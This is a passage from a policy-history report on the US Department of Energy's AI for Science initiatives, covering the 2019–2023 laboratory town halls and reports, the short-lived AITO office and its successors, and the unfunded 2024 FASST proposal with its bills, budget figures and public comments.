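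Stevens and Lockwood both saw scientific data as one of DOE's main strengths, and neither wanted to take over the existing supercomputers. Stevens also wanted scientists to start building applications on open models right away and replace those models as better ones appeared. They disagreed about whether the government needed to make its own large models or could rely on access to models made by others.

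For open science, the evidence favors Lockwood's case against training large models from scratch, but he goes too far in claiming that a language model adapted to one field is never as good as a larger general one. The astronomy model that a team adapted from Llama on Frontier matched GPT-4o in that field with only 8 billion parameters. The example still supports his wider case, because the team started from a model that Meta had paid to train.

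Stevens's argument is stronger for classified work. The weapons laboratories cannot send classified material to a company's online service, which rules out the simplest form of distillation for much of their work. They need a model on their own machines, but they do not have to train it themselves. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install a model at Los Alamos, which offered another way to get one but left the laboratories dependent on the company for the next version.

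Of his arguments, the one for independent expertise is the hardest to meet by buying from a company. People who have prepared the data, watched a run fail and traced the cause can judge a company's claims better than people who have only used its products. DOE could gain much of that knowledge from runs like AuroraGPT's, which used less than a thousandth of the computing that a trillion-parameter model would need. But some failures appear only in much larger runs. To learn about those, the department would need to do a large run of its own or have staff work on a company's.

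## The AI for Science town halls and reports, 2019 to 2023

Stevens had been arguing for a national AI program since 2019, when the laboratories' AI work still consisted mostly of separate projects such as CANDLE and CosmoFlow. That year he and two other laboratory managers, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Lawrence Berkeley, began collecting ideas for one large program. They modeled the effort on the laboratories' 2007 town halls on exascale computing, which had led to more than ten workshops and eventually to the exascale machines. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols (2019) reminded DOE's computing advisers of this history and told them that the organizers wanted "ideas for the next big thing."

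### Four town halls in 2019

The meetings took place between July and October 2019 in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists 357 registrations for Argonne's meeting, 330 for Oak Ridge's, 349 for Berkeley's and 273 for Washington's, a total of 1,309. About 100 more people took part online. Participants came from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. Anyone who registered for two meetings is counted twice in the total, so the laboratories' own figure of "more than 1,000" participants is safer.

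The Washington meeting was partly for officials. The agenda in ORAU's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* lists remarks by Paul Dabbar, then DOE's under secretary for science, and a panel from DOE, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. The three organizers then presented AI's "killer applications." The officials had reason to be interested because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February 2019 to give priority to AI research.

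### The 2020 report

The laboratories published their conclusions in February 2020, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020). Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science* has sixteen chapters, each written by a different team. Eight cover fields of research: materials and chemistry, the environment, biology, high-energy physics, nuclear physics, fusion, manufacturing and energy infrastructure. Five cover computing, including the mathematics of AI, data and chips. The remaining three cover imaging, AI "at the edge" (on or beside an instrument) and links between research facilities.

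Many of the teams wanted automated, or "self-driving," laboratories. The biology team warned that automation without careful choice of experiments would only produce more data of little value.

The teams also had to explain why DOE could not wait for industry. The hardware team gave the most concrete answer. Companies trained their models on millions of small labeled items, such as photographs, while a DOE project might have only hundreds of simulations with dozens of variables each. Tesla's chip for self-driving cars responded in about 10 milliseconds, but an electron microscope experiment could need an answer in 100 nanoseconds, 100,000 times faster, because the beam quickly damages the sample. The team also wanted models that obey known physics, such as the conservation of energy.

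These are good reasons for DOE to pay for research on instruments and small datasets, but much weaker reasons for it to build general-purpose models. Whether DOE should build such models became the main dispute a few years later.

### A program on the scale of exascale

The director of the Office of Science then asked the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) to study the subject. A subcommittee first met in February 2020. It heard from the town hall organizers and from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and later from the drug maker GSK, General Electric, Cerebras and Intel.

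In its September 2020 report, ASCAC (2020) recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative with funding on the same scale as the exascale effort. The Exascale Computing Project alone cost $1.8 billion, not including the computers themselves. The initiative would have four closely linked parts: applications, algorithms, software and new hardware. It would start with a research phase to choose the hardest scientific problems and the tools they required, followed by development and deployment. Research would continue throughout because deployment would raise new questions.

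The subcommittee also wanted a common system to connect instruments to AI computers, a graduate fellowship in data-intensive science, and more work with other agencies and countries. It found that commercial AI was "not sufficient" for DOE's needs because scientific data are often sparse and unlabeled, and because scientists need to know how far they can trust a result. DOE's next proposal on a comparable scale was FASST, in 2024.

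### The 2022 workshops and the six approaches

In summer 2022 the laboratories held three more workshops. NNSA joined the Office of Science in guiding the work, and the three weapons laboratories joined Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge on the program committee. Oak Ridge's member was Kothe, who directed the Exascale Computing Project. The results appeared in May 2023 in Argonne's report *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*.

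In 2024 Stevens said the two rounds involved more than 1,300 researchers. The 2019 round alone had that many registrations, so the figure may repeat the earlier count.

The new report starts with methods instead of scientific fields. Stevens explained that AI was moving toward fewer, more universal models, so a method developed for one field could serve many others. The table shows the six methods and the uses he listed for them.

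| Approach | How it works | Possible uses at DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse design | Starts from a desired property and searches for a structure that has it | Energy storage, proteins, polymers, weapons modernization |
| Autonomous laboratories | A model plans experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next round | Materials, chemistry, biology, X-ray and neutron sources |
| Surrogates | A neural network imitates a slow simulation | Large sets of climate simulations, exascale codes |
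| AI for programming | A model writes, translates or speeds up code | Moving old codes to new machines, quantum computing |
| Control of complex systems | A model learns from sensor data to predict and adjust a system | Accelerators, reactors, power grids, buildings |
| Foundation models | One broad model adapts to many tasks | Forming hypotheses, mathematics, combining published knowledge |

Stevens promised "zettascale now" from surrogates. A zettascale computer would be a thousand times faster than an exascale one, so an exascale machine can in a sense do a zettascale machine's work by using a surrogate that runs a thousand times faster than the simulation it replaces. The comparison holds only where the surrogate is accurate, and it excludes the computing time for the simulations needed to train the surrogate.

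### What changed between the two reports

**Language models.** In 2020 the foundations team mentioned language processing mainly as a way to find information in scientific papers. One of its examples of progress was a program that could pass eighth-grade science exams. Three months after the report came out, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could do many language tasks without further training. The 2023 report has a chapter on foundation models. Its workshops took place before ChatGPT's release, so the laboratories had recognized the trend before the public did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the laboratories were writing the report, and they cited this as evidence that the research was urgent.

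The 2020 data team wanted scientists to be able to find and reuse each other's results. It complained that many laboratories kept data in old formats without notes on how the data were produced, and that researchers rarely published negative results. By 2023 the laboratories needed the same data to train large models. Storage systems that had served mainly as archives would have to supply data during a computation, and slow storage could delay the whole training run.

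**Computing.** The 2020 teams expected Frontier and Aurora to run simulations and AI side by side, with small chips at the instruments for quick decisions. The 2023 report emphasizes scale much more, attributing the most promising advances in AI to it and calling for computers beyond exascale. It also recommends closer and less traditional partnerships with industry, partly because such machines would be so expensive.

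In 2020 the laboratories' main worry about AI was that a model would be wrong. A network might learn a false correlation, fail outside its training data, or rely on a sensor that an attacker had tampered with. The foundations team therefore asked for "assurance," meaning evidence that a model was fit for its intended use. The laboratories still wanted this evidence in 2023, but they added dangers to society, including bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs and the use of powerful tools by "bad actors." They also presented AI as a race with other countries and warned that companies were hiring away their scientists.

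Technical progress explains much of this shift. Stevens listed language models, image generators, protein folding, automated programming and the first exascale machine among the changes between 2019 and 2022. The sponsors had also changed, and with NNSA involved, national security became a main theme and the case for a large program was no longer only scientific.

### Four early forecasts in 2026

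The computer science team of 2020 expected people to describe what they wanted and let software write the program. The team hoped that beginners would finish supercomputing tasks in a tenth of the time experts needed, with programs that ran ten times faster than the experts' own. The general forecast came true early. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often completes jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The team listed plain language, formal specifications and worked examples among the ways to give instructions, and plain language became the main one. The numerical goals are hard to check because the team did not define a test.

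**Training costs.** The hardware team warned that the cost of training the largest models was growing tenfold each year and that money and environmental damage would eventually set a limit. The foundations team cited estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for one large network. Even from $10 million in 2020, six years of tenfold growth would bring the cost to $10 trillion, so the trend could not last. Computing did grow more slowly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which comes to

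6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, at most about 320 times as many. The number therefore grew less than threefold a year, although the largest models may have used more. The hardware team had also expected better training methods to hold down costs, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models supports that expectation.

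**Weather and climate.** The environmental team wanted models that could predict conditions from a day to decades ahead, at scales from one locality to the whole planet. Argonne's AERIS has achieved the shorter-range forecasts, and Oak Ridge's ORBIT-2 adds local detail. Forecasting decades ahead is much harder for a network trained on past weather, because a warmer climate may fall outside the range of its training data.

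The materials team expected scientists to discover new materials and complex chemicals a thousand times faster. In an example from the same chapter, machine learning cuts the time to develop a new class of battery materials from 14 years to less than five, about a threefold speedup. The thousandfold figure is plausible only for screening candidates on a computer. Scientists still have to make and test a material, and a factory has to produce it at a reasonable cost.

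The data team described how this might work in 2030. In its example, scientists ask an AI system for a cheap solid-state battery. The system studies the literature and past experiments, suggests materials, and runs its own tests in automated laboratories. Within weeks, the scientists can consider manufacturing. In November 2025, the order launching the Genesis Mission still called for the basic parts of such a system. The mission aims to double scientific productivity, a far more cautious goal than a thousandfold gain in one field.

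### Experts with a stake in the answer

The laboratories were well placed to find the practical obstacles to using AI in science because their staff ran the instruments and knew how badly organized much of the data was. Argonne had the same problem a few years later with AuroraGPT's training data. The teams were also fairly open about AI's weaknesses, and the hardware team admitted that nobody could predict which algorithms would be popular in ten years.

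They were much less well placed to judge how much money DOE should spend. Argonne National Laboratory lists 52 people as chapter leads for the 2020 report, and all but one, from the fusion research company General Atomics, worked at a DOE laboratory. The organizers were looking for the next large program as the exascale effort neared its end, and their own laboratories would receive much of the funding. Participants in the town halls discussed what AI could do for science but did not test whether the same money would achieve more as university grants or as purchases of commercial software.

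DOE's managers were not very independent of the organizers either. In October 2019 Barbara Helland, the head of ASCR, presented the plans to another group of advisers. The title slide of her presentation, *AI for Science* (Helland 2019), credits all three organizers with helping her.

ASCAC's review was broader because the subcommittee also questioned companies and other agencies, but it relied heavily on the town halls. The review took its four-part structure from the laboratories' report and repeated, almost word for word, that report's sentence on what American leadership in AI would depend on. ASCAC's support is therefore weaker evidence than an independent assessment would have been.

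The biggest mistake of 2020 was to expect so little from language models. The participants were probably thinking about the problems they already had, such as slow simulations and too much data from instruments. Self-interest does not explain the mistake, because a laboratory that wanted a larger budget had every reason to predict that language models would succeed. Inviting more people with the same background would not have corrected it, but a review led by people who were training large language models and had no claim on DOE's budget might have.

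The reports influenced policy. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed DOE to work with companies, universities and other agencies on foundation models for science, energy and national security. In 2024, Stevens showed a summary of the order that described this as consistent with the priorities in the laboratories' report, published five months before the order.

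## The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, 2019 to 2025

President Biden's October 2023 order also told DOE to set up an office to coordinate its work on AI and other new technologies. DOE already had the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO), which Energy Secretary Rick Perry had created four years earlier to coordinate AI research that other offices funded. DOE closed AITO within weeks of the order, and its replacement lasted until November 2025.

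### Perry's coordinating hub

Perry announced AITO in early September 2019, while the laboratories' town halls were still under way. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) calls it the "coordinating hub" for AI across the department. It would also help American researchers access federal data, models and supercomputers. FedScoop's *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology’s ‘Golden Age’* noted that the department had released few other details. The first director, Cheryl Ingstad, took office five months later, according to the Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE’s Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020).

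The office had a weak legal basis. Perry created it as secretary, in response to President Trump's February 2019 order on AI, so it had only the powers the department's leaders chose to give it. Official descriptions soon became more ambitious. In the president's budget for fiscal year 2021, the Office of Management and Budget made AITO responsible for "guidance and oversight" on AI throughout the department. In *Testimony of Secretary Dan Brouillette*, Perry's successor promised that it would "coordinate and oversee" AI work. But in April 2020 the department had still not approved a document defining AITO's powers.

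### Four staff and $7 million

AITO received $2.5 million for fiscal year 2020, its first full year, according to a budget table from the Department of Energy (2020). The department requested $4.9 million for 2021, but Congress provided $2.5 million again. The Department of Energy's *Summary by Organization* (2022) shows that Congress cut the office to $1.0 million for 2022 and that the department requested $2.6 million for 2023. Congress kept it at $1.0 million. The department requested nothing for AITO in its *FY 2024 Congressional Justification* (2023).

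The four years total $7.0 million. In 2023 DOE announced a single $29 million set of awards for machine learning and data in fusion research, about four times that amount.

The Department of Energy's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) lists four full-time staff and $2.0 million for their salaries and benefits. At $500,000 each, this is far above federal pay, so the money was probably meant to cover other people or costs. AITO could not have carried out the plan with only $1.0 million. The request also cut the travel budget from $100,000 to $10,000, very little for a Washington office that was supposed to coordinate 17 laboratories around the country.

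### The advisory board's larger plan

Perry also asked his outside advisers how DOE should use AI. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2020) formed a working group led by Samantha Ravich, a security specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Thomas Rosenbaum, the president of the California Institute of Technology. The group met with DOE's leaders and with staff from four of the laboratories.

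The group found important AI research at DOE but no system for passing data, models or lessons from one project to the next, so each team started from nothing. Scientists said they had to become AI experts to finish their own research. The group also found that DOE gave too little attention to the security of AI systems and offered AI specialists no clear career path.

The board proposed a much larger organization, which it called the DOE-wide AI Capability. A central facility would house shared data, computers, software and a staff of AI experts, and every laboratory would have a branch office. The organization would serve the weapons and energy laboratories as well as the science ones, and would decide which data to keep and which to protect. Ravich and Rosenbaum wrote that the real test of such an undertaking was the resources committed to it, and asked for significant, long-term funding.

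Ingstad replied to a draft of the report in April 2020. She agreed with most of it and suggested that AITO take on many of the proposed powers, but she objected to centralizing too much. She argued that specialists in the electric grid or network security should stay close to the people who run those systems. She also thought the board's focus on scientific discovery was too narrow for a department that operates power lines and computer networks.

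Ingstad's objection was reasonable, but a central library of data and tools would not have required specialists to move. The board had seen only four laboratories, although the laboratories' own 2020 report made a similar complaint about data. In its final report that August, when AITO was 11 months old, the board still found that DOE lacked an "institutional home" able to carry out an AI strategy. AITO never received the money or staff to become that home.

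### What AITO produced

AITO built a database of the department's AI projects, the AI Exchange, to help managers find gaps and avoid paying for the same work twice. In early 2020 it held summaries of more than 300 projects. AITO's first survey for the advisory board, done around the same time, did not cover the laboratories, where most of DOE's AI research took place. By November 2023 the database held more than 1,800 projects and 530 specific uses of AI, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges* (2023). DOE had made about 180 of those uses public. Part of the growth must have come from better counting, so the totals are a poor measure of how fast AI spread.

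DOE could use the inventory to meet a December 2020 executive order that required agencies to keep track of their AI. The department's auditors also relied on the inventory's totals. Whether it changed any spending is less clear, since DOE does not appear to have published an example of a project that it merged or dropped because of the inventory.

AITO wrote the AI Risk Management Playbook, a reference guide to AI risks and possible ways to reduce them, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2022 AITO was revising it, partly in response to comments from other agencies. The inspector general counted the playbook as progress but still found no common minimum standards for AI in the department. In August 2023 the chief information officer's office, rather than AITO, wrote DOE's advice to staff on generative AI.

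In August 2020 AITO announced the First Five Consortium, a group that would develop AI tools to help first responders save lives and property. The Department of Energy's archived web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* featured it prominently among the office's news. Less than two years later, AITO's chapter in the 2023 budget request described the office's partnerships and outreach at length but did not mention the consortium. AITO had probably stopped treating it as a priority by then.

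Ingstad's plan for the office began with a DOE-wide AI strategy and a long-term roadmap. In 2022 AITO was still asking for money to "refine" the strategy, and in late 2023 the inspector general found that the department had no detailed roadmap.

AITO's best idea was probably the AI Advancement Council, which it set up in 2022. The under secretary for science and innovation and the head of NNSA co-chaired the council, and AITO organized its work. This brought DOE's two chains of command together, and unlike AITO, the chairs had authority over the budgets. A task force under the council began developing principles for trustworthy AI and ways to test AI systems. The council had existed for less than two years when DOE closed AITO.

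### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

In November 2023 the inspector general reported that DOE planned to move AITO into the Office of Science and give it more staff, but the department dissolved it instead. FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the decision just after DOE announced the new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET), which opened that December. Much of AITO's work went to the Office of Science and the chief information officer. The latter had a budget of $215 million in 2023, so work on the department's internal AI rules at least went to an office with the staff to do it.

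The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) took over AITO's main purpose. The presidential order of October 2023, quoted in the Department of Energy's 2024 document *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, called for an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across DOE's programs and all 17 laboratories. CET also covered biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. Its director, Helena Fu, was also DOE's chief AI officer, and the order gave CET a stronger position than AITO had held. Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer, became responsible for the department's own safe use of AI.

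CET was also the public sponsor of FASST. It presented the plan to the department's scientific advisers and issued the 2024 request for public comments that Lockwood answered. CET had no FASST program to run because Congress had not funded one.

### The reorganization of November 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but CET remained until DOE reorganized that November. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) and the American Institute of Physics report that CET then became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear* notes only that DOE no longer listed CET.

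The renamed office lost the lead on AI. Holland & Knight reported that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would lead and coordinate DOE's work on AI and advanced supercomputers. FedScoop suggested that the new office might take on some of CET's functions. The new office was the department's third for coordinating AI in just over six years.

| Office | Period | Origin | Role in AI |
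|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office | September 2019 to December 2023 | Secretary Perry | Coordination, inventory, risk guidance |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | December 2023 to November 2025 | President Biden's AI order | Coordination, work under the order, sponsor of FASST |
| Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps | From November 2025 | New name for CET | No longer the lead office |
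| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | From November 2025 | DOE reorganization | Coordination of AI and supercomputing |

Both offices created in 2025 report to the under secretary for science, who also oversees the Office of Science and 13 of the laboratories. That puts coordination and most of the civilian research money under one official. This arrangement may not be enough by itself, because by 2022 AITO was also under the official responsible for the Office of Science.

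### What the auditors found

The inspector general's 2023 review was the most direct official assessment of DOE's AI governance while AITO existed. It described the department's progress in AI as "program specific and site specific," with little agreement on department-wide policies. Many plans set broad goals without explaining how to reach them, which made progress hard to measure.

The same review shows how hard it could be to get information from the laboratories' contractors. In March 2022 the inspector general asked ten contractors at five DOE sites for payroll records, to look for fraud. The contractors said they would refuse, and for more than a year the department did not make them comply, although their contracts required it. The chief information officer had also tried to list the data systems in use across DOE, but the inspector general called the results "not sufficient or even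 usable." The inspector general, who was in open dispute with the department over the payroll records, may have judged it harshly. But the advisory board, which had no such dispute, had reached similar conclusions about AI three years earlier.

A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), examined AI in the department's intelligence work. According to the audit, DOE was primarily responsible for only two of the 13 requirements in a 2022 law on intelligence agencies. FedScoop's report that the department had met only one of the 13 therefore makes the failure sound worse than it was. The audit recommended that DOE stay focused on the funding it needed to comply, as Smith (2024) reported in *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence*.

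In December 2025 the inspector general again found that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI, and called for clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk. The new AI office was only a month old, so the finding mainly reflects the two years under CET, when changing the office in charge had not solved the problem auditors described in 2023.

### Could a small office steer the laboratories?

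The advisory board based its case for a large organization on money, and the history of DOE's AI projects supports that case. Other offices or the laboratories controlled the supercomputers, AuroraGPT and the town halls, and AITO had no large part in any of them. A laboratory director had little reason to change a research plan for an office that could not fund or stop the work.

The case for a small office assumes a more modest job that does not require a research budget. The department needs someone to know what AI it uses, make sure that teams can share data, and set minimum rules for safety and security. A headquarters office with a large research budget might also have competed with the laboratories instead of helping them.

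AITO did only part of even this smaller job. It kept an inventory that outgrew the first, incomplete survey, but it did not set binding standards. The auditors mainly complained about missing rules, not missing research, so a bigger grant budget would not have fixed the problem. AITO needed someone with authority over the laboratories to make its playbook mandatory and enforce it. The two chairs of the AI Advancement Council had that authority over nearly all the laboratories.

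## The FASST proposal of 2024

In May 2024, five months after CET opened, DOE proposed a national AI program of the kind the laboratories had wanted since their 2019 town halls. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry," according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. A roadmap followed on July 16. Congress considered two bills to authorize the work but passed neither and never gave FASST a budget.

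### Four pillars

DOE divided FASST into data, computing, models and applications. It would convert decades of experimental and simulation results into data that AI models could learn from, and build AI supercomputers that used much less energy than existing ones. The laboratories would then train foundation models on the new machines and adapt the models to tasks such as finding battery materials or managing a power grid. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024), researchers would also study the models to learn how large AI systems behave and how to make them safer.

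FASST would include separate models for open science and for national security, and the security models could be trained on classified data. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology specialist at the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that a model trained on a large body of secrets would give an adversary a single target from which to extract them.

Helena Fu, CET's director, said FASST would focus on problems that companies would not or could not invest in, and would use models that had learned the "language" of biology, chemistry or physics. DOE did not intend FASST to compete with chatbots.

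### A laboratory leader's targets

The announcement gave few details. The fullest account of FASST's size comes from a talk that Stevens gave to DOE's computing advisers in late May. He described it as a "sketch of a plan." The targets in the talk were his, and DOE repeated none of them in its July press release.

Stevens proposed 11 foundation models. Most would each cover a group of related fields, such as materials and chemistry, particle physics, or the electric grid. One would process the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and coordinate the other ten. His plan, which included 1,000 trillion tokens of data and 2,000 staff, set goals for each year, shown in the table. A hub was a center that would run the models and support their users.

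| Fiscal year | Hubs | Models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active DOE users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

### Do the numbers fit together?

The computing targets roughly match the models. Suppose that a set of trillion-parameter models reads all 1,000 trillion tokens once, with each model taking only the data from its own fields. The total comes to

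6 × 10^12 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^27 operations

Stevens wanted to divide the hardware equally between training models and running them, so about 500 AI exaflops would be available for training in 2030. That hardware would take about 14 months to train a set of models if it ran at 32 percent of peak speed, the share Oak Ridge reached with a trillion-parameter model. This is slightly too slow to produce a new set every year, but smaller models or a mixture-of-experts design would shorten the training enough.

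Stevens wrote that DOE needed 200 AI exaflops, ten times its current AI computing, which puts the current level at 20. The basis for that figure is not entirely clear, since Frontier and Aurora together have a rated peak of up to 67 exaflops. He may have used their measured speeds on the mixed-precision benchmark, which total about 21.

Power would have been a harder problem. Stevens wanted research toward a machine that delivered 1,000 AI exaflops on 100 megawatts, or 10 AI exaflops per megawatt. El Capitan delivers about 1.5 AI exaflops per megawatt.

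The schedule left most of the data preparation until the end. The totals for individual fields add up to 1,000 trillion tokens, but Stevens expected only 100 trillion "in first few years." If that means three years, the laboratories would have to prepare 450 trillion a year in the last two, more than 13 times the earlier rate. The early models could still have had enough training data. Split evenly among the eight models planned for 2028, 100 trillion tokens would give each about 12 trillion, not far below the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.

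Staffing looks tight. Stevens estimated that developing and evaluating each model would take around 100 people, according to *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), an article from the American Institute of Physics' news service. Twelve models would take about 1,200 of the 2,000 staff, leaving about 800 to prepare the data, run 12 hubs and build 60 applications. Stevens described the data work as labor-intensive.

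Two of his targets do not match the yearly table. Elsewhere in the slides he called for 100 applications, not 60. He also told the advisers that DOE should be able to serve about 200,000 researchers a day, ten times the table's figure for 2030. The larger number includes outside scientists who use the laboratories' facilities, which may explain the difference. The difference greatly affects how much hardware DOE would have to buy to run the models.

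These faults are ordinary in an early sketch. More seriously, Stevens did not say what FASST would cost, only that it would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate group had just proposed for all nondefense AI research.

### The $455 million request

In March 2024, before it announced FASST, the Department of Energy (DOE) requested $455 million for AI in its *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024). Some accounts put the request at $425 million, but the department's own document is more authoritative, and Axios and AIP also reported $455 million. AIP calculated that the request was 53 percent more than DOE had spent on AI in 2023, which implies that it spent just under $300 million that year.

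The request covered AI work throughout the department rather than FASST specifically. It included basic research, AI safety and the detection of foreign nuclear programs. Much of this work would have gone ahead without a new initiative. CET was to receive only $5 million of DOE's budget for its own coordination and oversight.

Kaushik called the $455 million budget request a starting point and thought FASST would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staff member told Axios that the laboratories had discussed support at that level in briefings the year before.

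### The Senate and House bills

On July 10, 2024, Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill to authorize FASST. The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It required at least eight AI research centers at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and at least 500 new researchers. It also reserved a tenth of the money for education and training.

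Beyond science, the bill would have required DOE to assess whether AI systems could help someone build a weapon, deceive their operators or act against human intentions. Other sections dealt with data centers' electricity use and with using AI to speed up permits for energy projects. Axios (2024) reported that the bill would also have given CET a basis in law. That might have protected the office from an abrupt closure like AITO's.

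An authorization legally permits a program and usually caps its budget, but a separate appropriations law must provide the money. A 2021 defense law had already authorized up to $262 million for DOE's AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9461*. The Senate bill would have raised that cap about ninefold.

The FASST bill was on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's agenda for September 26, when Manchin said he was "particularly proud" of it, according to the committee's *Opening Statement* (2024). The committee approved the bill on November 19, at Manchin's last business meeting as chairman. The committee cleared a record 75 bills that day, according to its *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024).

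By then the committee had removed the funding for FASST from the bill. The version it sent to the full Senate kept FASST, the eight centers and the 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion a year, the minimum funding for each center and the share for training. The only remaining authorization of funds was in a new section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories, which authorized "such sums as may be necessary."

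The House had a smaller bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, covers much of the same research but does not mention FASST. The House Science Committee approved an amended version by voice vote that September.

| Provision | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill after committee | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorized for AI | $2.4 billion a year for 5 years | No amount | $300 million a year for 6 years |
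| New centers | At least 8, with $30 million or more a year each | At least 8, no amount | At least 2 institutes |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | No number |
| Names FASST | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither bill became law. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists no action on the Senate bill after the committee's vote, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

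### What Congress appropriated

The appropriations committees had mostly finished their work on DOE's 2025 budget when Manchin and Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize FASST on July 10. The House committee had approved its version the day before, and the Senate committee approved its own on August 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2024), the House committee proposed $150 million more for the Office of Science than in 2024, and the Senate committee proposed $360 million more. Those increases had to cover every field the office supports, from particle physics to fusion.

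FASST would have cost $2.4 billion a year, almost seven times the larger increase and more than a quarter of the Office of Science's budget. NNSA and the energy offices would have shared the cost.

Neither spending bill became law. The House began debating its version in July but then postponed it. In March 2025 Congress passed a stopgap law for the rest of the fiscal year, which held the Office of Science at its 2024 level of $8.24 billion. Such laws generally bar agencies from starting new programs.

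DOE could still pay for related work from its existing budget. It announced the $68 million in grants for scientific foundation models in September 2024, and Argonne continued AuroraGPT with its own research funds. These projects followed FASST's aims but were a small fraction of the program that Stevens had described.

### Answers from the public

On September 12, 2024, DOE asked for public comments, due by November 11. In December it reopened the request until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest." DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still described FASST as a proposed initiative. The new deadline fell four weeks after President Trump took office, so his administration would decide what to do with the comments.

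Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, wanted DOE to make FASST's data and models public by default. It argued that free models would help small companies and research groups that could not afford commercial ones, and that outside experts would find flaws the developers had missed. It also asked DOE to publish how much energy and water its AI systems used, saying that researchers had too little reliable data. Mozilla recommended buying hardware from American startups where possible. It had a stake in these recommendations because it funds open-source AI and invests in startups, but publishing the energy data would cost DOE little and would be useful regardless of who supplied the hardware.

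Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, made a broader case for government AI in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). It argued that companies neglect research with little commercial value and that a few dominant firms could raise prices or let quality fall. With a public program, the government would also have staff who could check companies' claims independently. The group favored releasing models' trained parameters, but only in phases and after tests by people trying to make the models misbehave. Those precautions have to work before release, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

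The software industry supported FASST but wanted a large part in it. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, wrote that DOE could not reach the planned scale without commercial computing. It recommended using several cloud providers alongside the laboratories' own machines, with common standards so that DOE would not depend on one supplier. It also suggested methods for training a model on sensitive data without collecting the data in one place, which could help when institutions hold records they cannot share.

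SIIA was probably right about the scale. Stevens's target for 2030 equals the peak 16-bit performance of about 23 El Capitan supercomputers, and DOE had taken four years to buy Frontier. But SIIA's evidence was mainly Stevens's remark that FASST could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale machines. The remark shows that DOE would need more computers, but not that it should rent them. SIIA's members include companies that would profit if DOE rented.

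Lockwood questioned whether the leading AI companies wanted DOE's business. Older suppliers such as HPE and AMD exist to sell technology to others, while companies such as OpenAI want to use their models to solve problems themselves. Lockwood quoted Microsoft's chief executive, who had told investors that demand for running finished models was so high that the company turned away customers seeking raw GPUs for training. DOE would therefore have to offer such companies more than money. Lockwood did not settle what that might be, although scientific data and expertise are the obvious candidates.

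### What did "foundation model" mean?

Lockwood's most damaging criticism was that DOE had not made clear what it wanted to build, because it used "foundation models" to mean both trillion-parameter models and much smaller scientific ones. The two require very different budgets, machines and partners, and Lockwood warned that no company could commit to a partnership until DOE chose between them.

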